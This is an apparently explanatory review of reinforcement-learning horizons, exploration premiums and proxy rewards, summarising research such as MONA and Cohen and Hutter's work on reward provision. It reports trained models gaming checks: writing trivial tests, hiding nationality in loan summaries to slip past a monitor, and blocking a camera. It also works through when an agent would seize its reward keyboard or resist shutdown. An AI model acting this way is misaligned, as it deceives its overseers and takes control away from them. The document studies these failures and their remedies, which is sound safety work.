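An exact agent acts on the horizon it is given. In a trained system, the horizon is a setting in the training algorithm, and the learned behaviour may reflect a different horizon.

An actor-critic algorithm trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate the discounted reward that will follow. To maximise discounted reward from the start of an episode, the algorithm should weight an update to the actor t rounds in by γ to the power t. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, point out that practitioners usually omit this weight but keep the discounted critic. The resulting system doesn't maximise the discounted total that its γ seems to define. Where the designers want undiscounted reward, Zhang and colleagues interpret the critic's γ as a compromise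 that affects how well the critic can learn. In that case, γ is weak evidence of how far ahead the designers want the system to look.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners trained with γ = 0 really ignore the future. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
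|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting gives 1/2 more reward in the current round. Cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward, so an agent should cooperate if it weights that reward by more than 1/2. A myopic agent should always defect, even though always defecting gives a reward of -1/2 per round and always cooperating gives 0. Krueger and colleagues measured how often the agents cooperated.

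With a simple learning algorithm and γ = 0, the agents learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, a method for tuning many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth of the learners with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts the copies' learning rates. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated most of the time, even though the rewards and γ had not changed. Population-based training compared learners by the reward they were earning, and learners that had been cooperating earned more.

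Krueger and colleagues varied the outer loop to find what caused the cooperation. One version maximised total reward over a window of recent steps and produced cooperation only when the window was longer than one step, so selection over a longer period is one cause. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every step. Their explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperating is correlated with higher rewards.

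The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Researchers ran Q-learning with γ = 0, which in this setting means keeping an average reward for each move. Cooperation mostly follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection mostly follows defection and earns −1/2, so cooperation can have the higher average even though defecting always gives more immediate reward. When the researchers started the learner with one invented memory of a bad defection, it cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. It always learned to defect without that kind of start.

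They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so the next learner to arrive gets the benefit of cooperating. Cooperation fell close to the level without an outer loop, although a population of ten learners with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Swapping also removed the failures in Q-learning. It didn't help in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had improved accuracy faster but also shifted users' interests further. The researchers think swapping is unsuitable there because the copies diverge, so the best recommendations differ between them.

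Cooperating in this game gives up reward now for more reward later, as exploring does, although the game has nothing to discover. An outer loop that compares total rewards should favour both. In the two-round bandit with a sure payment of 0.52, a learner that tries the arm first earns more in total, on average, than a myopic one. Selection on total reward would therefore keep that behaviour, even if each learner's own updates used γ = 0. This is an inference from the experiment, which didn't include a bandit.

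### One-step optimisation with an overseer's approval

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggests that myopic training may make agents less prone to some kinds of misbehaviour, because they have no incentive to accept a loss now for a gain later. But the user then has to judge which actions will turn out well, and remains responsible for avoiding long-term harm.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed this idea in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Training maximises only the current step's reward, but that reward includes an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines steps that don't work separately to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. The researchers compared MONA with ordinary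 reinforcement learning in three environments, two of which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The model writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code that has to pass them. An automatic check scores whether the tests are correct, but not how much of the problem they cover. The researchers prompted the model to program badly at first, so that training had something to improve. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA received the same reward signals and had a lower measured reward, but it wrote better code.

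In the loan application task, the model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the right decision every time and cash flow predicts it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide the nationality in the rewritten text, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and the monitor hardly ever caught it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score.

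An agent on a small grid earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can score with both. The one-step agent with approval pushed in a single box. The agent became more likely to block the camera as the researchers lengthened its optimisation horizon. When they made the approval noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

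A longer horizon doesn't always produce longer-term strategies. In an auction environment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents could have taken turns winning at very low prices. Ordinary training, which counted the whole series of auctions, should have rewarded taking turns. The agents tried it but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect problems in the learning setup.

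An agent that plans further ahead doesn't always earn more. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the other path and gets −91. Only optimising over the full horizon is guaranteed to do at least as well as optimising over any shorter one.

MONA's design has drawbacks. An agent trained with it almost always earns less of the measured reward than one trained the ordinary way, and can't easily learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that baffled top players until the game was over. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. A model trained with MONA might still follow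 plans over several steps, because the method only removes the incentive that training gives for them. They note that a language model trained only to predict the next word can still write a coherent paragraph. In the camera environment, though, MONA removed the hack from an agent that already had it when training began.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval in the camera environment with approval that a simple classifier learned from examples. The first two rows of the table come from data the DeepMind team released, and the third is Heath's best run.

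| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat. Heath trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. Longer training could bring back the intended behaviour, the hacking, or both.

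### How approval brings the premium back

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected future reward under the best plan, a one-step learner behaves exactly like one that optimises over the full horizon. This holds for any known decision process, including a Bayes-adaptive one, where the learner's beliefs are part of the state. A learner with γ = 0 and perfect approval therefore has the full learning premium.

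In the two-round example, a one-step learner compares 1/2 plus the approval for trying the arm with p plus the approval for taking the payment. Its premium is the difference between the two approvals at the point where it is indifferent. The learner's own prior now matters only through the expected reward of 1/2, and the overseer's beliefs and horizon do the rest:

| What the overseer assumes about the arm | Premium of the one-step learner |
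|---|---|
| Trying it teaches nothing | 0 |
| Uniform prior, one later round | 0.056 |
| It always succeeds or always fails, one later round | 0.167 |
| Uniform prior, nine later rounds | 0.198 |

The learner can explore even when the overseer wouldn't. Suppose the payment is 0.52 and the overseer always chooses whatever currently looks best, so it would take the payment in both rounds. If it accurately estimates what its own choice in the second round would earn, it gives an approval of 0.593 for trying the arm and 0.520 for taking the payment. The learner's totals are then 1.093 and 1.040, so it tries the arm. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that when the approval is the expected future reward of some policy, the learner earns at least as much as that policy does.

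They warn that approval shouldn't depend on what happens after the action. In one experiment with the loan applications, they replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The hacking returned, because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. They rank ways of building approval by how much the approval depends on later events. In the safest, overseers predict whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. At the other end, the overseer plays out the real episode and passes on the reward, which is ordinary training.

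An overseer can still approve exploration under this restriction, since anyone can forecast the value of information before seeing the result. But if the overseer overrates or underrates unfamiliar options, the results don't correct that error through the training signal. An overseer who dislikes anything unfamiliar can also make the premium negative.

### What a shorter horizon costs

A myopic learner gathers information only when the option that looks best happens to be informative. Discounted learners can settle permanently on a worse option, and shortening the horizon makes this more common. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) studies learners that always choose the option that currently looks best, in problems where one option's rewards can carry information about others. These learners can get permanently stuck on a "decoy", an option whose own rewards fit a model of the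 problem in which it is the best choice.

Giving each learner a few rounds to explore doesn't guarantee that the group will keep trying the better option. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) study a long line of agents who choose between two arms with unknown success rates, or skip a round. Each agent plays a fixed number of rounds, at least two, sees the full record of everyone before it, and plans optimally for its own rounds, so it has a positive premium in ordinary cases. Banihashem and colleagues prove that if each try slightly reduces the agent's reward, there is still a positive probability that the line abandons the better arm after a bounded number of tries. The average loss then grows in proportion to the number of agents.

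For example, suppose a standard drug cures 55 per cent of patients and a new one cures 70 per cent. Each doctor treats two patients, reads all the earlier records and starts from a uniform prior on the new drug. The first doctor tries the new drug on the first patient, because its indifference payment of 5/9 is just above 0.55. If it fails, which happens 30 per cent of the time, nobody tries it again, because even a success on the next try would raise its expected cure rate only to 1/2. That is still below the standard drug's rate, so no doctor with two patients could gain from trying it.

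A doctor with 100 patients would still try the drug after that failure. The doctor could give it to one more patient, then to ten more if that patient recovers, and to all the rest if at least six of the ten recover. This plan alone would cure about 1.3 more patients on average than using the standard drug throughout. A line of such doctors can also abandon the better drug, since the theorem covers any fixed number of rounds. Banihashem and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of this that shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows, but they leave open how fast the true probability falls.

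In a short problem, the loss from settling on a worse option may be acceptable. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* splits a greedy rule's loss into the loss from trying arms before abandoning them and the loss from settling on the wrong one. The second part is the probability of settling wrongly, times the gap between the arms, times the number of rounds. Making that probability zero requires exploration that never stops, which can lose more reward than it saves if there are few rounds.

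The rule in that paper plays the arm with the highest score, (successes + α)/(tries + β), where the designer chooses α and β to make untested arms look good. With α = β = 3, a drug that has failed its first patient scores 0.75, and after two failures it scores 0.60, still above the standard drug's 0.55. After a third failure the score falls to 0.50 and the rule switches to the standard drug. A drug that cures 70 per cent of patients fails its first three less than 3 per cent of the time, although longer unlucky records can also make the rule give up on it. After the first failure, a doctor with a uniform prior expects the drug to cure a third of patients, so the score of 0.75 has the same effect as a premium of 0.42, even though the rule looks only one round ahead.

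## What does the premium do when the reward is an uncertain proxy?

So far, the learner's reward has been exactly what its designer wants, but designers can rarely arrange this. They reward a recommender for clicks because they can't measure satisfaction, or a coding model for passing tests because they can't measure code quality. The learner then optimises a proxy that is partly wrong. Whether it allows for this error affects both its estimates and the premium it places on trying something new.

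### The optimiser's curse

The highest of several unbiased estimates tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose a manager compares three projects that are all worth 0, and the error in each estimate averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the manager who picks it gets 0.85 less than expected on average. With 30 projects, the average disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay.

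The curse is weaker when the projects differ in true value, because the project with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the manager picks the best project 73 per cent of the time and should expect a disappointment of 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior and choose the option with the highest posterior mean. Suppose the true values of projects vary around 0 with variance 1, and the errors have variance 3. The posterior mean is then a quarter of the estimate. Among three projects, the highest estimate averages 1.69, while that project's true value and posterior mean both average 0.42. Selection doesn't bias the posterior mean because it is already the average true value over all the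 cases in which the manager would see these estimates, and the manager's choice depends only on the estimates.

This correction lowers the manager's expectations, but it can change the choice only if some estimates are noisier than others. A reader of the essay gives an example with ten boxes of coins. The first certainly holds 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest label is 60, but all nine hold 45. Other readers asked where the prior should come from. Statisticians often estimate it from the options themselves, using a hierarchical model. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), its author co-wrote a paper with this remedy that appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's.

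A learner with correct beliefs avoids the curse but still adds the learning premium. In the two-round example, the learner is willing to give up a sure 5/9 to try an arm from which it expects 1/2. Over many such arms, it averages 1/2 on the first try and 10/9 over both rounds, both as expected. Someone would be disappointed only if they mistook 5/9, the sure reward at which the learner is indifferent, for a forecast of the next reward.

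### How proxy error changes the premium

Suppose an arm's true value per round, V, has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner sees only a proxy, U = V + E. The error E is normal with mean 0 and variance 3, is independent of V, and is the same in every round, so one play reveals U and further plays reveal nothing more.

U has variance 4, so a learner that mistakes the proxy for the real reward gives the arm a prior standard deviation of 2. A calibrated learner, which models the error correctly, estimates V as U/4 after seeing U, so its estimate has a standard deviation of only 1/2. When one play reveals all that can be learned about a normal arm, the premium is proportional to this standard deviation, so the first learner's premium is four times the second's. At γ = 0.99, the premiums are 3.44 and 0.86.

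If V has variance 1 and the error has variance r, the proxy's standard deviation is √(1 + r) and the calibrated estimate's is 1/√(1 + r). The premium based on the proxy is therefore 1 + r times the premium based on the calibrated estimate.

| Error variance (r) | Premium if the learner trusts the proxy, γ = 0.99 | Premium if it models the error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 1.22 | 2 |
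| 3 | 3.44 | 0.86 | 4 |
| 8 | 5.16 | 0.57 | 9 |
| 99 | 17.2 | 0.17 | 100 |

As the proxy gets worse, the trusting learner adds a larger premium because it mistakes the spread of the errors for real differences in value, while the calibrated learner adds a smaller one because it can learn little about V from a bad proxy.

The trusting learner's mistake also affects what it does after the trial. Suppose r = 3 and the alternative is a sure payment that is really worth 3 per round. The trusting learner tries the arm because its premium, 3.44, exceeds 3, and keeps it if the proxy reads above 3, which happens about 7 per cent of the time. In those cases the proxy averages 3.88 and the true value averages 0.97. At γ = 0.99 the learner expects the trial to gain 2.8 in total, but it loses 16.4 on average. Only 3 of that is lost in the trial itself. The other 13.4 comes from the cases in which a misleadingly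 high proxy reading makes the learner give up the sure 3 for ever.

In practice, a proxy is more accurate for some options than for others, and designers have checked it against what they want only in familiar cases. For two arms with the same prior on V and error variances of 1/4 and 8, the trusting learner's premiums are 1.92 and 5.16, while the calibrated learner's are 1.54 and 0.57. The trusting learner is therefore drawn to options where the proxy is untested, while the calibrated learner prefers those where it is reliable. The trusting learner has this preference only if it believes that the proxy varies widely in untested cases.

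### When a high reading is bad news

With normal errors of a known size, a higher reading always means a higher expected value, but this is not true if the proxy occasionally breaks down. Suppose V is again normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is usually exact, but with a small probability it is broken and adds an error with a standard deviation of 10. The table gives the calibrated estimate of V for five readings.

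| Proxy reading | Never broken | Broken 0.1% of the time | Broken 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.97 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.15 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

A true value of 5 is so unlikely that a reading of 5 is mainly evidence that the proxy is broken. If the learner has to pick one of these five readings, it should pick 5 under the first prior, 4 under the second and 2 under the third. The three priors give almost the same estimates for readings of 1 and 2, which the learner sees most often, so ordinary experience provides little evidence about which prior is right. But the prior determines what the learner does with extreme readings.

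### Can a prior over the errors solve the problem?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking its target once people optimise it. The optimiser's curse is one form of this problem, and Bayesian reasoning removes the curse if the learner's beliefs are right. Some AI alignment researchers have argued that an agent could avoid Goodhart's law in general by representing its uncertainty about what its designers want, but others dispute several steps of that argument.

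The first assumption is that the agent's distribution over true values and errors is correct. If it is, the agent can do no better than choose the option with the highest posterior mean, and its estimates need no further correction. But the agent is a small part of the world it is modelling, so all its hypotheses may be false. In that case, Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee in general that the agent's errors will shrink. Its highest estimates could repeatedly prove too high without the agent lowering them, because none of its hypotheses describes that pattern.

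A separate calibration check would catch some of these errors. If options the agent scored above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, the agent can lower such scores and choose an option scored at 0.98 instead. This works for mistakes the agent has made many times, but not for readings that nobody has seen before, which an agent produces more often the harder it optimises.

A broad prior, which is another suggestion, gives every plausible goal some weight, but the agent can still sacrifice one goal for the others. The weight only determines how readily it does so. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to three candidate goals. Plan A achieves 0.6 of each, while plan B fully achieves two and none of the third. Plan B averages 0.67, so the agent chooses it, and if the third goal is the right one, the agent's designers get nothing.

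Defenders of the approach reply that the candidate goals would be more alike than this, because they all have to fit the same evidence about what people want. A plan that scores very low on one will therefore usually do badly on others. Critics answer that the candidates agree only where there is evidence, and that a search for the highest score tends to lead to plans for which there is none. The agent could multiply the weighted scores instead of adding them, which would give plan B a score of 0. It would then never sacrifice a candidate goal completely, but any candidate with a little weight could rule out a good plan, and the agent would no longer be maximising expected value.

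The strongest argument for agents that are uncertain about their goals is based on the value of information. When a plan is good under some of an agent's hypotheses about its goal and bad under others, the agent has a reason to ask its designers before acting. The learning premium then benefits the designers, because the agent gives up some immediate reward to find out what they want. Critics accept this, but point out that the agent will give up only a limited amount of reward for an answer, and that some of its hypotheses may be impossible to tell apart with the available evidence.

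### When there is nothing left to learn

Michael Cohen argues in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* that an agent that is very uncertain about its goal, but expects no future observation to change its beliefs, behaves as if it were certain. It maximises the probability-weighted average of the candidate goals. Uncertainty changes its behaviour only when it expects to learn more. Cohen proposes measuring this expectation by how far the agent expects its beliefs to move over the next m steps.

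For the normal arm with an error variance of 3, the calibrated learner's variance for V is 1 before the first play and 3/4 after it. The variance then stays at 3/4 because every later play shows the same U. The learner's premium is therefore zero after the first play, even though most of its uncertainty remains, and it treats the arm exactly like one whose value is known to be U/4.

Cohen adds that an agent's expected information gain under its own policy soon goes to zero. A reader asked what justified "soon", since the theorem Cohen cited covers only the limit. Cohen replied that the total expected gain over all steps should be finite, so the gain can't stay above any fixed level forever. Any caution that comes from expecting to learn is therefore temporary, and the agent needs a good understanding of its goal before that caution ends.

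Another reader thought the main difficulties were instead giving the true goal some weight in the prior and deciding how the agent should interpret what it sees as evidence about that goal. No fact about the world settles which interpretation to choose. The reader thought that if designers solved both problems, maximising the average would be fine, even though the agent would then prevent people from shutting it down. A third reader questioned whether an uncertain agent would be cautious at all, because uncertainty gives it a reason to look for evidence about its goal, and the most informative action may not be a careful one.

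### Experiments on the source of the reward

An agent may want evidence about where its reward comes from. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) study an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Its designers send a large reward to show that something in the world pleases them. The agent may conclude that the goal was for the reward to be sent, and no observation can refute this.

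*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes two models that an agent unsure of what its reward measures might hold. In the first, its reward is whatever number somebody enters at a certain keyboard. In the second, its reward is how satisfied its operators are. Both models fit everything the agent has seen as long as the operators honestly enter how satisfied they are. An agent that plans for learning would benefit from seizing the keyboard to see which model is right.

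The premium determines how probable the keyboard model must be before the agent tries seizing the keyboard. Suppose honest work gives a reward of 0.8 per round. Seizing the keyboard gives 1 per round for ever if the keyboard model is right, and 0 for one round if the satisfaction model is right, after which the agent can return to work. With γ = 0.99 and a probability p on the keyboard model, the agent expects to lose 0.8 − p in the first round and gain 0.2 · 99p in later rounds, so it tries the keyboard if p is above 3.8 per cent. The threshold is 29 per cent with γ = 0.9 and 80 per cent for a myopic agent. If the operators would respond to a failed attempt by shutting the agent down for good, the threshold is 80 per cent at every horizon.

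In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Their conclusion applies to agents that plan well for what they may learn. An agent that plans with its average model, as the simplest approximation to a Bayes-adaptive planner does, has no premium, so its threshold in this example would stay at 80 per cent however patient it was.

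Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss several remedies and their concerns about each. One is myopia, which MONA puts into practice. Another is quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of the actions that a trusted policy might take. Any action is then at most 100 times as likely as under the trusted policy. If that policy has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the agent's chance is at most one in 10,000, whatever is wrong with its proxy. But the agent can't learn much about actions the trusted policy rarely takes.

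### Planning for the worst case

Cohen and Hutter propose an agent that reverses the premium on unfamiliar actions. It selects world-models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. Like the Mentee agent of Cohen, Catt and Hutter, it sometimes hands control to a mentor. To decide when, it draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and defers if the mentor would do clearly better under those models than the agent's own worst case. It also defers if its worst case is zero reward.

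The earlier arm, which pays either 0 in every round or 1 in every round with equal probability, shows the difference. At γ = 0.99, a Bayes-optimal learner that can return to a sure payment prefers the arm to any sure payment up to 0.99. A pessimist with β = 0.95 keeps both models, so its worst case for the arm is 0 and it prefers any positive sure payment. Its premium is −0.5 at every horizon. But if the bad model has a probability of only 4 per cent, the good model alone has more than β of the probability, so the pessimist ignores the bad model and values the arm at 1. Guarding against unlikely disasters therefore requires a β very close to 1.

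Cohen and Hutter's main safety result covers any event that a program of limited complexity can recognise. With probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c·w), the agent will never be the first to cause the event. Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model, and c is the relative weight of a twin that matches it until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Like the twins in Leike's dogmatic prior, this one keeps its share of belief until the event happens. If β is high enough for the agent to keep considering the twin, causing the event has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses something else or defers. In this case the designers block exploration on purpose, and they don't have to describe the disaster in advance.

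The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w is 1/1,000 and c is 1/100, β must be at least 0.9999999 for a 99 per cent guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true model already has a large weight when the agent takes over.

Like Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while its probability of deferring goes to 0. It can also do better than the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains in complex environments because people often fail to use patterns that are 99 per cent certain, but their argument for this is informal.

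The agent gives up discovery. The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so the agent is as reluctant to be the first to cause something wonderful as something terrible, and it depends on the mentor to show it that anything new is safe. The mentor can also cause the disaster. The agent is intractable except with very simple model classes, the performance results hold only in the limit, and the true environment has to be among the agent's models.

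In the keyboard example, a pessimist that still considers both models will not experiment, because the satisfaction model predicts a low reward for doing so. Cohen and Hutter offer this as a reassuring but informal argument and say the worrying argument deserves to be taken more seriously.

### Uncertainty aversion inside the Gittins index

Economists have long observed that people avoid options whose probabilities they don't know. Treetanthiploet's Oxford thesis, *Stochastic Control Approach to the Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2021), illustrates this with Daniel Ellsberg's problem. A box holds 100 red balls and 200 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people prefer betting on red to betting on yellow, but prefer "yellow or black" to "red or black". No single set of probabilities justifies both choices. A person who assumes the worst would make both, because the probability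 of yellow could be as low as 0 and that of "red or black" as low as 1/3.

An ambiguity-averse bandit learner has reason both to avoid an unfamiliar arm and to try it. *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (Samuel Cohen and Treetanthiploet, 2019) accounts for both. Its learner has a set of possible probability distributions for each arm and judges every stopping rule by its worst case over that set. The set can come from several priors or from a confidence interval, and it can shrink as results come in.

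Earlier researchers had defined an index of this kind and proved that it was optimal for a single arm. With several arms, it is not optimal in the usual sense, because the worst case for one arm can depend on the state of the others. The learner's judgements can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose it will lose 1 if a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias land the same way. Before either toss, its expected loss is 1/2 whatever the bias, so its worst-case expected loss is also 1/2. Once it sees the fair coin land on either side, its worst-case expected loss rises to 1, because the other coin could be certain to match.

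Cohen and Treetanthiploet therefore weaken the definition of optimality. They give each strategy a running compensation for its costs, fixed one round in advance, and call a strategy optimal if its total compensation never exceeds any other strategy's. If the arms are independent, always playing the one with the best robust index is optimal in this sense. Their proof adapts Weber's argument about the gambler and the casino. The guarantee is weaker than Gittins's because it doesn't ensure the best worst-case total.

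In their numerical example, the learner is optimistic in some situations and pessimistic in others, and Treetanthiploet's analysis suggests that aversion to uncertainty eventually outweighs the benefit of learning. We can see why from a rough calculation for normal arms with unit noise. The learner adds the ordinary premium at γ = 0.99 and subtracts one standard deviation of its remaining uncertainty.

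| Results seen | Learning premium | One standard deviation | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.316 | +0.04 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.100 | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.032 | −0.03 |

For well-tested arms, the premium shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of results, while the standard deviation shrinks only in inverse proportion to its square root. This learner switches to a sure payment earlier than a Bayes-optimal one. After 100 results, it switches when the arm still has a 67 per cent chance of being better, compared with 29 per cent for the Bayes-optimal learner.

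This kind of aversion by itself doesn't protect a learner from a bad proxy. As the proxy's results accumulate, a confidence interval narrows around the proxy's average, and the penalty vanishes even if that average is far from the true value. To stay cautious, the learner has to include the proxy's error in its set of possibilities, and the penalty never goes away. With an error variance of 3, the remaining standard deviation after one reading is 0.87. A learner that subtracts this from its estimate would prefer the arm to a sure payment of 0 only if the proxy read above 3.46, which happens about 4 per cent of the time. A calibrated learner would prefer the arm half the time. Even if both saw the reading without giving up any reward, the cautious learner would keep less than a quarter of the calibrated learner's expected gain. The caution has no benefit if the model of the error is correct,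 so it is worthwhile only if the designers think the model could be badly wrong.
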